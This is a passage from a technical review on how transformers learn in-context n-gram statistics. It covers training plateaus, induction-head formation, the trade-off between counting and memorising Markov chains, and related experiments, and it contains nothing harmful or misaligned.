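Gibson and colleagues keep the softmax and simplify the network differently. Each sequence comes from a new random chain, which makes the tokens interchangeable, so each block of the query-key matrix reduces to a single number that scales a test of whether two tokens are equal. The reduced network has eight such parameters, plus a score for each distance between tokens in each layer. Its output is a weighted mixture of the last token, the first layer's average, the second layer's average of the tokens, and the second layer's average of what the first layer stored.

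Trained on the last token of each sequence, the reduced network shows the same plateau and sudden drop. Nearly all of its attention parameters stay at zero. Two do not:

- δ is the score that the first layer gives to the previous position over all others.
- β is the score that the second layer gives to a stored copy of the current token, the same attention scale as in the earlier sections.

When both are very large, the network is a statistical induction head. At the start both are zero, and both layers attend evenly to everything. Training soon removes the last token from the mixture, because predicting a repeat is a poor guess on average. The other three ingredients then each have a weight of 1/3. While attention is even, they equal the single-token frequencies, so the network is on the plateau.

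If every sum over the sequence is replaced by its expected value, the loss near this point is approximately

(single-token loss) − a · β · δ,

with a positive constant a. Changing β alone does nothing, since every position has stored the same mixture of tokens. Changing δ alone does nothing either, since no head compares what the first layer stored. The gradient on β is proportional to δ and the gradient on δ is proportional to β, so both are zero at the starting point. Raising both lowers the loss, and raising one while lowering the other increases it. A flat point with downhill and uphill directions is a saddle, and gradient descent started exactly there would never leave.

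The formula also does not determine the direction, because β · δ is positive when both are negative. Gibson and colleagues resolve this by calculating the small terms left out of the expected values. They find two weak biases, both towards the induction head.

**The bias on δ.** Averaged over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one before the current token. If the chain leaves a token and returns on the next step, the two transition probabilities come from independent rows, and their product averages 1/V². If it stays on the same token for both steps, the same transition probability is squared, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. With ten tokens and a flat prior, the chance of a return therefore averages 10.8% instead of 10%. This means a first layer that attends a little more to the previous token produces a slightly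 better average to send straight to the output. The finished circuit does not use this direct path.

**The bias on β.** Suppose B often follows A. Positions that hold a B then have an A just before them more often than other positions do. While the first layer attends evenly, it stores at position i the average of all tokens up to i, and this extra A contributes 1/i to that average. If the current token is A, a slightly positive β therefore shifts a little attention towards the B's, and B is likely to come next. Over all positions, these contributions add up to the harmonic sum H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about ln T + 0.58.

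Near the plateau, the two parameters then grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I · H_T / (3T) and dδ/dt ≈ F / (3T),

where t is training time. F measures the excess chance of a return and equals (V − 1)/(αV² + V), or about 0.08 for ten tokens and a flat prior. I is the average over chains of

Σ_u p(u)² · ( Σ_m P(m|u)² / p(m) − 1 ),

where p is the stationary distribution and P(m|u) the probability that m follows u. The bracket measures how far the row for u is from the stationary distribution, and it is zero only if the two are the same. If all ten tokens are about equally common, I is also about 0.08, so β grows faster than δ by a factor of roughly H_T, which is 6 for a sequence of 256 tokens.

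### Why slow growth ends in a sudden drop

During the plateau, β and δ grow steadily while the loss barely changes, in large part because of the softmax. At position 100, a previous-token head with score δ splits its attention as follows.

| δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share on the previous token | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

The head still mostly averages the whole sequence at δ = 2, but it is a fairly clean previous-token head by δ = 6. The two parameters reinforce each other. A larger δ makes the stored tokens more informative, which strengthens the gradient on β, and a larger β increases the benefit of storing the right token. Gibson and colleagues plot the loss over β and δ and find a shallow basin around the starting point, tilted slightly by the two biases, with a cliff where both parameters reach a size of about one.

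The length of the plateau follows from the speed of the faster parameter. Since β grows at a rate proportional to H_T/T, the predicted time until the drop is proportional to

T / log T

if training applies the loss only to the last token. (The paper writes N for the sequence length.) In autoregressive training, which applies the loss at every position, the model also learns from short contexts, where the biases are stronger. Averaging H_n/n over all lengths n up to T gives a time proportional to

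2T / (log T)².

Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should therefore lengthen the plateau by a factor of about 3.2 with the loss on the last token and 2.6 with the loss at every position. The circuit takes longer to form even though longer sequences contain more evidence about the chain, because each predecessor makes up a smaller part of what a first layer that attends evenly stores.

Gibson and colleagues also tested the theory by replacing the second-to-last token of each generated sequence with a random one. This removes the correlation behind the bias on δ but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to training time t, while δ will now grow only through its coupling to β. The growth rate of δ is then proportional to β, and so to t, which makes δ itself proportional to t². In their measurements, both parameters grew linearly in the original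 task, while in the altered task β grew linearly and δ quadratically. This change in δ's exponent is stronger evidence for the theory than the shape of the plateau, which several other explanations might also produce.

The measured transition times also followed T/log T, both in the reduced network and in a more ordinary two-layer transformer with learned embeddings and matrices but no MLP between the attention layers. Those runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learned score for each relative distance. Gibson and colleagues report that the scaling also holds for autoregressive training with this setup, but that more elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduce effects the theory doesn't capture. This matters because most transformers, including those of Edelman and colleagues, are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's step by the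 recent size of its gradient, so a parameter with a weak gradient can still grow quickly. The formulas also assume an unlimited supply of chains. With few chains, a model may memorise them before the drop arrives.

### Why bigram prediction is a plateau on the way to trigrams

The two-parameter account covers the step from single tokens to bigrams. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a more general result about plateaus, showing that the gradient is almost zero at every lower-order predictor. Its model is the two-layer design with one copying head per context token, and the matching head's average is used directly as the prediction.

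Their argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For any weight θ, it is the average over sequences of

Σ_m ( q(m) − p(m) ) · ∂ log q(m) / ∂θ,

where q is the model's prediction and p the true distribution of the next token. The first factor is the model's error, and the second is how the prediction responds to a small change in the weight.

Suppose the chain has order 2, the model predicts from the last token alone, and that token is A. The true probability of C is 0.7 after B A and 0.1 after C A, and the two contexts are equally common. The best prediction from A alone is 0.4, which is 0.3 too low after B A and 0.3 too high after C A. If a small change in any weight would shift the prediction equally in both contexts, the errors cancel on average and the gradient is zero, even though both predictions are wrong.

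In the lower-order configuration, a small change to any one weight doesn't help the model tell the two cases apart. The head for the older token writes only zeros, and the matching head ignores the part of the vector where that token would go, so again changing either one alone has no effect on the prediction. Small changes to the active heads don't help either, because a softmax with a large scale hardly responds to small changes in its scores.

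The cancellation is exact only in the limit of infinite sequence length T and infinite attention scale, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. Their bound on the gradient has two parts. One shrinks exponentially with the attention scale, and the other is proportional to the squared error of the lower-order counting estimate. They state that the second part also shrinks exponentially with T, but the squared error of a frequency estimated from n observations normally shrinks as 1/n, so 1/T is the safer reading. This agrees with the biases Gibson and colleagues report, which shrink as 1/T and (log T)/T. At any finite length, a small gradient remains, and at the single-token plateau it points towards the induction head.

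Varre and colleagues also trained their model with two copying heads on 32-token sequences from order-2 chains with five possible tokens. Both heads first attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one was redundant. Then one head switched to the token two steps back, and the loss fell to the trigram level. With order-3 chains, the test loss plateaued at the losses of the order-0, order-1 and order-2 counting estimators before reaching that of the order-3 estimator.

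The theorem describes only the loss surface, so it doesn't show whether training reaches these points, how long it stays there, or whether it escapes because of noise, curvature or the small leftover gradient. Nobody has yet worked out the equivalent of the β and δ calculation for the step from bigrams to trigrams.

### Proofs that training arrives

Two sets of results trace training until a working circuit forms. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) covers sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, including order-1 Markov chains. Chen et al. cover chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Both analyses effectively assume unlimited data by using the expected loss over all possible sequences, and both use the attention-weighted average directly as the prediction. They differ in which parameters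 they train and how they initialize them.

| | Nichani and colleagues | Chen et al. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainable parts | first-layer position scores, second-layer matching matrix | a feedforward selector, first-layer position scores, the matching scale |
| Order of training | position scores, then matching matrix | selector, then position scores, then matching scale |
| Position scores at the start | all equal | each copying head strongly prefers its own distance |
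| Matching head at the start | already favours equal tokens, weakly | scale just above zero |
| Matching scale at the end | grows like log T | (log T)/8 |

Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient on the position scores measures how strongly two positions are associated. For a Markov chain, the signal for attending d steps back is

Σ_{a,b} Pr(token a, then token b after d steps) · P(b|a) / p(b) − 1,

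averaged over the prior. At d = 1, this is a standard measure of dependence, the χ² mutual information between neighbouring tokens. No other distance can have a larger value, because a token's predecessor carries at least as much information about it as anything earlier does. In the three-token chain from the start of this report, the signal is about 0.30 for the previous token and −0.14 for the one before it. The score for the previous position therefore grows fastest and eventually takes nearly all the attention.

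The quantity I in the rate for β is closely related, but weights each token by p(u)² instead of p(u). For a single previous token, it equals the criterion that determines what the selector of Chen et al. learns. Their selector has one weight for every subset of the copied tokens, and training favours the subset with the highest criterion. The extra factor of p(u) penalises large subsets because their exact matches are rare. If all contexts are equally common, adding a token to the subset raises the criterion only if it multiplies the information by more than V, so training may select only part of the true context.

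A weak preference for equal tokens has to exist before the copying layer can learn, so the orders of training in the table don't contradict the finding that the matching layer aligns first. In the proof of Nichani and colleagues, the gradient on the position scores is proportional to the matching head's initial strength and would vanish if that were zero, so the proof builds the preference into the initialization. In the analysis of Gibson and colleagues, the bias on β supplies it. The matching scale grows to its full size last. Chen et al. prove that this growth first accelerates, at a rate proportional to the exponential of the scale, and then slows down.

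The proofs train the parts one at a time for convenience. Chen et al. argue that their three stages would still occur in sequence if all the parts trained together, because the selector converges exponentially fast, the copying heads polynomially, and the matching scale more slowly still. Their experiments with joint training gave similar results. Nichani et al. fix the rest of the network to the pattern they observed in trained, unrestricted two-layer models. They also replace the last token of each sequence with a uniformly random one, a condition that Chen et al. remove.

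Chen et al. start from a stronger assumption. They describe it as slightly breaking the symmetry between the copying heads, but their condition on the initial scores means that, with three heads, each starts with at least 98.9% of its attention on its own distance. The proof therefore shows how training combines heads that already copy the right tokens. It does not cover the step in the experiment of Varre and colleagues where two heads attend to the same token until one moves. Nichani and colleagues name that symmetry between heads as the obstacle to extending their own proof to longer contexts.

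## When does a model count, and when does it recall a chain seen in training?

When every training sequence comes from a new chain, a model can store only the prior. If the sequences come from a fixed set of K chains, it can store the chains themselves, work out which one produced the sequence so far, and predict from that chain's matrix. To study when models do this, Park and colleagues drew between 4 and 2,048 matrices over ten tokens, with rows from a flat prior, and trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences from those chains. The sequences were new at every step, so the model could memorise the chains but not the sequences. They tested the models on both the training chains and newly drawn ones.

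Recall needs much less evidence than counting. For random chains over ten tokens, each observed transition gives on average about 0.9 nats of evidence for the true chain over another, so a few dozen transitions are usually enough to identify one chain among 128. Counting has to estimate 90 free probabilities. Gibson and colleagues computed the ideal losses for 128 chains and found that recall from transitions came close to its best loss after about 100 tokens, while counting needed about 10,000 to reach a comparable loss.

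### Four predictors

Park and colleagues describe four predictors. Two of them count, and ignore the training chains:

- **Unigram counting** predicts each token by its share of the sequence so far.
- **Bigram counting** predicts (N(u, m) + 1) / (N(u) + V), which is add-one smoothing.

The other two, which they call retrieval, average the rows of the stored matrices:

prediction for m = Σ_n w_n · P_n(m|u),

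where P_n is the matrix of stored chain n. The weight w_n is proportional to how often chain n occurs in training, multiplied by how well the chain explains the sequence x₁, x₂, …:

- **Unigram retrieval** multiplies the stationary probabilities p_n(x_i) of all tokens so far.
- **Bigram retrieval** multiplies the transition probabilities P_n(x_i | x_{i−1}).

Suppose a model has stored two chains over three tokens, and the two chains were equally common in training. Chain 1 is the chain from the start of this report. Chain 2 repeats its current token with probability 0.6 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.2. For the running example, A B A C A B B A, the token totals favour chain 1 by a factor of 2.2, while the transitions favour it by a factor of 225.

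| Predictor | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram counting | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Bigram counting | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

After eight tokens, bigram retrieval almost reproduces chain 1's row, but it would make the same prediction with the same confidence even if the sequence came from a third chain.

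More context can make retrieval worse on a new chain. The weights are spread over many stored chains at first, but as the sequence grows, nearly all the weight shifts to the chain that fits best. Park and colleagues found that with many tokens, a new transition matrix is usually further from the nearest stored matrix than from the average of all stored matrices, so relying on the best match raises the error.

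Counting and retrieval are both Bayesian predictions, but they use different priors. The prior for bigram counting is a Dirichlet distribution over transition matrices, while the prior for bigram retrieval includes only the K training matrices. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same two kinds of predictor in models trained on an urn-drawing task, linear regression or classification.

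### Telling the predictors apart

Park and colleagues tested whether a model uses transitions by shuffling the tokens of its input. Shuffling preserves the count of each token, so both unigram predictors give the same predictions as before. A bigram counter's predictions move close to the stationary distribution, because the shuffled tokens are roughly independent draws from it. The score is the increase in the predictions' KL divergence from the true transition matrix after shuffling, divided by the stationary distribution's divergence from that matrix. It is near 0 for a unigram predictor and near 1 for a bigram counter.

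In a separate test for recall, the researchers estimated the transition matrix implied by the model's predictions. They compared its distance to the nearest training matrix with its distance to the nearest matrix in an equally large random set. If the model recalls training chains, its matrix should be closer to the training set. The main text describes this test for new chains, but according to the appendix, the average is over sequences from training chains. If so, the test is weaker, because a model that counts accurately would also produce a matrix close to the training matrix that generated the sequence.

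The two scores divide the runs into four regions by number of chains and training time. In each region, the model's outputs are closest to the predictor expected there. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of chains rose to 64, then dropped abruptly. Above 64 chains, models predicted new chains almost as well as training chains.

The boundaries between regions are gradual in places, so Park and colleagues also fitted each model's output as a weighted average of the four predictors. They chose non-negative weights that minimise the squared error on sequences from training chains. This error was typically around 0.001 and reached about 0.005 near the boundaries. When they added four arbitrary predictors, the fit gave them almost no weight.

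The weights were fitted only on training chains, but they also predicted how well a model would do on new chains, with a predicted error that was always slightly too high. The researchers suggest that the model may rely more on recall when the sequence comes from a chain it has stored.

The fit describes only outputs, so it can't distinguish predictors that give the same output. In a long sequence from one of a few training chains, unigram and bigram retrieval both identify the right chain, so they make the same prediction. With many training chains, Gibson and colleagues found that models early in training resembled both unigram counting and unigram retrieval, because the predictions of both were close to uniform.

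### Generalisation that disappears

When Park and colleagues trained a model on 128 chains, its error on both training chains and new chains dropped at about 600 steps, when the induction head formed. The training loss then kept falling slowly, but the error on new chains rose again. According to the fitted weights, bigram retrieval was gradually replacing bigram counting. The same thing happened with roughly 32 to 1,024 chains. Earlier work on other tasks had called this the transient nature of in-context learning.

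The reversal happens because bigram retrieval gives a lower training loss than counting does. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving the network towards retrieval for as long as the network can store more about the training chains. Performance on new chains does not affect training.

One test used the repeating pattern 0 1 2, which a random chain would be unlikely to produce. In the counting phase, the model continued it with 100% accuracy. After more training, its accuracy fell to one third, because it followed the training chain with the most similar transitions.

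Changes to the network moved the boundary in the direction one would expect if counting and memorising compete:

- Vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for a counting phase from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues held the total computation fixed, so the wider model trained for fewer steps.
- Feedforward blocks with a sixteenth of the usual number of hidden neurons lowered it to 32 chains. With four times the usual number, the 64-chain model never counted transitions.
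- Learned position vectors raised it to 256 chains, probably because the previous-token head is harder to form with them.

With only two tokens, even 2,048 training chains produced almost no counting phase, partly because counting and recall give nearly the same predictions there. A two-token chain has just two free probabilities, so 2,048 random chains cover the possibilities densely, and a new chain is typically within about 0.01 of one of them.

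Lepage and colleagues found a similar boundary with 30 tokens, transition matrices with lopsided rows, and between 1 and 10,000 training chains. With many chains, models with vectors of length 32 or less neither memorised nor counted, and their loss stopped falling. The researchers' permutation code, which relabels the tokens at random in every sequence, works with a single training chain because one matrix over 30 tokens can be relabelled in up to 30! (about 10³²) ways. The runs lasted 10,000 steps, which may be too few to show whether recall would later replace counting.

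### The circuit that recalls

Gibson and colleagues used the connection-cutting method from their study of the counting circuit to trace how their ten-token model recalls a chain. The circuit for bigram retrieval, traced in a model trained on 32 chains, has four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous token into each position, as it does for counting.
2. The first MLP turns each neighbouring pair of tokens into a vector, the pair's encoding.
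3. The second attention layer averages the encodings over the whole sequence, with nearly equal weights. It doesn't look for matches.
4. The second MLP combines this average with the current token and outputs a row of transition probabilities.

In symbols, with λ for the encoding and ψ for the second MLP,

φ = average of λ(x_{i−1}, x_i) over the sequence, and prediction = ψ(current token, φ).

The researchers call φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. In the counting circuit, by contrast, the second attention layer's output depends strongly on the current token, which selects the positions to average.

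The encoding has to be nonlinear. A linear encoding of a pair has the form f(a) + g(b), where a is the older token and b is the newer one. Averaging it over pairs gives the average of f(a) plus the average of g(b), which loses all information about which tokens occurred together.

The two sequences from the start of this report, 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1, each have five neighbouring pairs. In both, the older tokens are three 0s and two 1s, and the newer tokens are two 0s and three 1s, so every linear encoding of the pairs gives both sequences the same average. A nonlinear neuron that computes max(0, newer − older) separates them. It outputs 1 only when a 1 follows a 0, so its average is 3/5 for the first sequence and 1/5 for the second. An attention layer can only form weighted averages of linear functions of its inputs, so the MLP between the two attention layers has to supply the nonlinearity.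 The counting circuit doesn't need the MLP because it selects the matching positions before it averages.

Averaging pair encodings works well for bigram retrieval. The logarithm of each chain's weight is a constant plus the sum of log P_n(x_i | x_{i−1}) over the sequence. If the encoding of a pair lists log P_n for every stored chain n, the average encoding gives each chain's sum divided by the number of transitions. In the two-chain example, the average over seven transitions is 0.77 nats higher for chain 1. However, averaging discards the sequence length, which determines how confident the prediction should be.

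The network need not use exactly this code, but Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders on φ and found that φ represents which chain is likely rather than the transition frequencies. During training, φ's information about the chain's identity grew towards its maximum of log₂ K bits for K chains, or 5 bits for 32 chains.

### Swapping the vector that identifies the chain

If φ identifies the chain, replacing it should change which matrix the model uses. Gibson and colleagues ran a model on one sequence and stored the output of its second attention layer at every position. Then they ran it on a sequence from a different chain and overwrote that layer's output with the stored vectors.

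The model's predictions now matched bigram retrieval with the chain identified from the first sequence and the current token taken from the second. For example, if the second sequence ended in B, the model predicted from the first chain's row for B. The reverse swap had the corresponding effect. This is strong evidence that the second MLP uses only φ to identify the chain. Any information about the chain carried by another path through the network had little effect on the prediction.

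A similar experiment worked for unigram retrieval, where the first attention layer's average of the tokens identifies the chain. The swap also worked in models trained on 64 and 128 chains, although the researchers had to keep many more connections to recover performance in these models than in the 32-chain model.

Park and colleagues looked for the stored matrices by converting the output of each neuron in the second MLP into a next-token distribution, then finding the neurons whose distributions were closest to given rows of the training matrices.

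| Training chains | KL to rows seen in training | KL to rows not seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network gave 0.34. With four chains, individual neurons hold recognisable rows of the matrices. With 64 chains, the difference is small, and reconstructing a row takes combinations of more neurons.

### About 94 chains: which circuit forms first

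Gibson and colleagues identified two thresholds in their ten-token model.

| Number of training chains | What happens after unigram counting |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 94 | unigram retrieval, then gradually bigram retrieval |
| From about 94 to an estimated 7,000 | bigram counting, which later gives way to bigram retrieval |
| Above an estimated 7,000 | bigram counting, which should last |

The test for the lower threshold was whether the second layer's induction parameter (its total attention on matches) ever exceeded 0.45. With about 94 chains, some of the 64 runs with different random seeds formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

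Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race between counting and memorising. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. If unigram retrieval becomes useful first, a counting circuit would improve predictions only a little. A shortage of storage can't easily explain the boundary, because the network has about 91,000 weights and 94 chains have only 8,460 free probabilities.

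To see why the leader stays ahead, suppose the network's prediction is a mixture

q = θ · q_a + (1 − θ) · q_b,

where q_a and q_b come from two circuits. Gradient descent raises θ whenever circuit a gives the actual next token a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient that reaches circuit a is in turn multiplied by θ, and the gradient that reaches circuit b by 1 − θ. The circuit that is ahead therefore learns faster and the other slows down, even if the slower one would eventually predict better.

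Two interventions support this account:

- **Slowing the counting circuit.** The researchers cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous token to a tenth of its value, without changing what the network computes. The threshold roughly doubled.
- **Speeding up memorisation.** They gave the second MLP a learned vector for the chain that had actually produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

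The first intervention is cleaner evidence than the second because it changes only the speed of learning, while the second also gives the model information it would otherwise have to extract from the sequence. In checks with few and with many chains, each intervention changed how fast the model learned its intended circuit and left the other circuit largely unaffected.

### About 7,000 chains: where storage runs out

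Above the lower threshold, the model counts first and memorises later. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes, from the formation of the induction head to the point where the training loss falls below that of bigram counting, which is impossible without memorising. The delay grew with the number of chains approximately as

1 / (K₂ − K)²,

where K₂ is the upper threshold. Their fit puts K₂ at about 7,000. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the delay, so nearby values of K are very expensive to test.

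A different measurement gives a lower figure. Here a chain is memorised if the model's loss on it is at least 0.001 nats below that of bigram counting. With up to about 256 chains, models eventually memorised nearly all of them, but the share fell as the number rose further. Extending that decline in a straight line gives zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, and a model that still counts at the end of a run might have switched to recall later.

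The 7,000 chains would have 630,000 free probabilities, about seven times the number of weights in the network. To find the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that keeps only the steps needed for recall. It receives the neighbouring pairs directly, encodes them with one MLP, averages the encodings and decodes the average with a second MLP. They then varied the size of each part.

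Adding a hidden layer to the encoder barely changed how many chains the network could handle, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the number about tenfold. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of φ, as long as φ had fewer than V² = 100 entries. Telling the chains apart is therefore easier than looking up the right matrix.

### The same design can also count

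The reduced network can't form an induction head because it has no matching head. But when it trained on a very large number of chains with a φ of about 100 entries or more, its loss on both training and new chains approached that of bigram counting. The same happened in the full transformer when the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend evenly. All four phases still appeared with vectors of about 100 entries.

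A φ with 100 entries can hold the frequency of each of the 100 possible pairs. The decoder can then use the current token to select the right row of this table and normalise it. With few training chains, however, the reduced network still identified stored chains and did poorly on new ones, even when φ had room for the table.

None of Park and colleagues' behavioural tests could distinguish such a network from one with an induction head. Both would score high on the shuffling test and show no preference for the training matrices, and a fit to the four predictors would classify both as bigram counting. The two would differ in the second layer's attention map.

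Replacing the second attention layer's output with a vector stored from another sequence should also separate them. Suppose the stored vector comes from a sequence that ends in A, and the receiving sequence ends in B. If the vector holds the whole table, the decoder can still select the row for B. If an induction head produced it, the vector holds only what followed A, so the model should predict from the row for A.

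## Do language models trained on text predict this way?

Large language models contain heads that look up earlier occurrences of the current context. When prompted with a simple random Markov chain, some of these models predict the next state about as well as counting the transitions in the prompt would. But such heads help predict text for different reasons than they help predict Markov chains.

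One difference is the size of the vocabulary. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, add-one smoothing would give the successor of a token seen once a probability of only 0.004%. Repetition in text is much stronger evidence than that. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured it in web text, using GPT-2's tokens:

| Length of text | Tokens that repeat an earlier token | Repeats followed by the same token as before |
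| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5% | 2% |
| 64 | 17% | 7% |
| 256 | 32% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 46% | 14% |

The repeats that help prediction are mostly exact copies, such as a recurring name or technical term. Tokenizers create more of these repeats by splitting rare words into pieces that always appear in the same order. The token that followed the previous "the" is much weaker evidence of what comes next.

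Text also has regularities that hold in every document. A model can store these in its weights and use them to make fair predictions before anything has repeated.

### Bigrams in the weights and bigrams in the sequence

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, combined stored and sequence-specific bigrams in one task. They generated sequences from a 65-character vocabulary using the bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare file, and kept these frequencies fixed throughout training. But each sequence also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by an output character chosen at random for that sequence. For example, if the trigger t has the output s, then s follows every t in that sequence, but t may have a different output in the next one.

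When all sequences shared the same triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the outputs with over 99% accuracy from a trigger's second occurrence onward. Accuracy was 95% when the triggers changed between sequences. A one-layer model reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to the trigger characters, so the attention weights had apparently memorised which characters need a lookup. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated character. The model could then predict either the retrieved character or one based on the stored frequencies, and it often predicted the retrieved character when the stored frequencies made it unlikely.

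The model learned the global bigrams first and the induction head later. Bietti and colleagues explain the first part by treating a weight matrix as a memory. Let u_i be the vector for the current token i and v_j the output vector for token j, and take the matrix

W = Σ α_ij · v_j u_iᵀ, summed over all pairs i, j.

If the vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors with many dimensions are, multiplying u_i by W gives the sum of the v_j weighted by α_ij, and the logit of j after i is about α_ij. Gradient descent changes α_ij in proportion to how often i occurs times the difference between the true bigram probability and the model's prediction. One matrix can therefore start learning the bigrams at the first training step, whereas the induction head depends on two attention layers working together.

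Each trigger has only one output, so copying the latest successor and averaging over all successors give the same answer. The task separates stored bigrams from in-context ones, but it can't show whether a model counts successors.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) tested how well transformers store a fixed n-gram model in their weights, rather than infer one from the context. It trained them on 50,000 strings from one random n-gram model at a time. When every context had arbitrary probabilities, smoothed counting over the training strings did better. For 6-grams over 16 symbols, its KL divergence from the true model was 50, compared with 86 for the transformers. When the probabilities came from shared representations of the symbols, the transformers did better on all but the smallest problems. For 12-grams over 256 symbols, their divergence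 was 34, compared with 90 for counting. Natural language is closer to the shared case, because similar words appear in similar contexts.

### A new language in every prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, designed a task that is closer to text because the context that matters has no fixed length. Each prompt consists of strings from a new random automaton, a machine with states. Each state allows certain symbols, and each symbol moves the machine to another state. Suppose state 1 allows only *a*, which leads to state 2, and state 2 allows *a* or *b*, which both lead back to state 1. Then *b* can follow only an odd number of *a*'s, so after a long run of *a*'s, the last few symbols aren't enough to tell whether *b* can come next.

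Their automata had 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols, with one to four equally likely symbols per state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and averaged about 382 symbols. The test automata were all new.

They trained ten architectures on between 150 and 40,000 prompts: a transformer, two variants with linear attention (a cheaper form without the softmax), four recurrent networks including Mamba, and three convolutional networks. They measured how often each model's top choice was a symbol that the automaton allows. They also measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

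Transformers did clearly better than the other architectures on both measures. Most of the others did worse than n-gram counting with back-off unless they had a very large training set. No architecture learned anything useful with a single layer, and only transformers kept improving as layers were added. Other researchers had used an easier test, recalling the one item paired with a given key, which hid these differences. Nine of the ten architectures learned it with 5,000 examples.

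Three kinds of evidence connect the transformers' success to n-gram heads, the paper's name for induction heads that match more than one token. The first is the attention pattern of a model with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous token, so together they bring information about the two preceding tokens to each position. The head in layer 5 then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. It doesn't favour tokens that the automaton produced from the same state, which a model that had worked out the automaton would be expected to do.

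The second is what small networks, trained as probes, can recover from the models' internal vectors. Bigram and trigram frequencies were easier to recover from transformers than from the other architectures, but raw counts were not. This fits the earlier point that softmax attention loses the counts when it normalizes.

The third is the outputs. Over the first 100 symbols, these were the distances from the predictions of a 12-layer transformer:

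| Compared with | Total variation distance |
| --- | --- |
| Learned mixture of unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Trigram counting with back-off | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch (fits an automaton to the prompt) | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

A two-layer transformer was closer to bigram counting (0.20) than to trigram counting (0.25). The learned mixture is a small network that receives only the three sets of frequencies, so much of what the large transformer does can be reproduced from short contexts. The vectors hold more than these frequencies, because probes could also tell whether two positions came from the same state of the automaton, and did so better than for other architectures.

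### Building the heads in

Akyürek and colleagues added such heads to other models rather than removing them from a trained one. They inserted three in a row, for contexts of one, two and three tokens. Each is built in as an exact induction head for its context length, and training affects only how the network uses the head's average.

On the automaton task, the distance between the predictions of GLA (a recurrent network) and the true distributions fell from 0.624 to 0.302 with the one-token head alone, and to 0.207 with all three heads. An ordinary transformer's distance was 0.203. The researchers then trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of text, replacing the second and second-to-last layers with the three heads and keeping the number of parameters the same. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

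| Language model | Perplexity without built-in heads | With built-in heads | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetNet (linear attention) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |

The transformer's improvement, about 0.07 nats per token, is the most surprising of the three because a transformer can learn n-gram heads on its own. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size don't learn them well enough from text. Longer contexts also matter, since one-token heads alone lowered GLA's perplexity only to 15.54, about a quarter of the full gain. The experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain in a much larger model trained on far more data.

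### When the heads appear in pretraining

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in the published version of the study that measured repeats in web text, asked when training on ordinary text produces induction heads. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens, and also studied models with up to 7 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with saved checkpoints. They detected induction heads using the repeated random tokens of Olsson and colleagues, scoring each head by the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

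The score stays low and then rises abruptly. The number of weight updates before the rise is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and C is the context size (the length of each sequence). Multiplying by B · C gives the number of training tokens. The formula implies, for example:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Training tokens |
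| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |

Both exponents are below 1, so with more tokens per update, the heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

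In Gibson and colleagues' theory for random chains, longer sequences lengthen the plateau, but in text they shorten it, at least when it is measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a recall task. A longer context makes the right position harder to find, but in text it also brings more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, which seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

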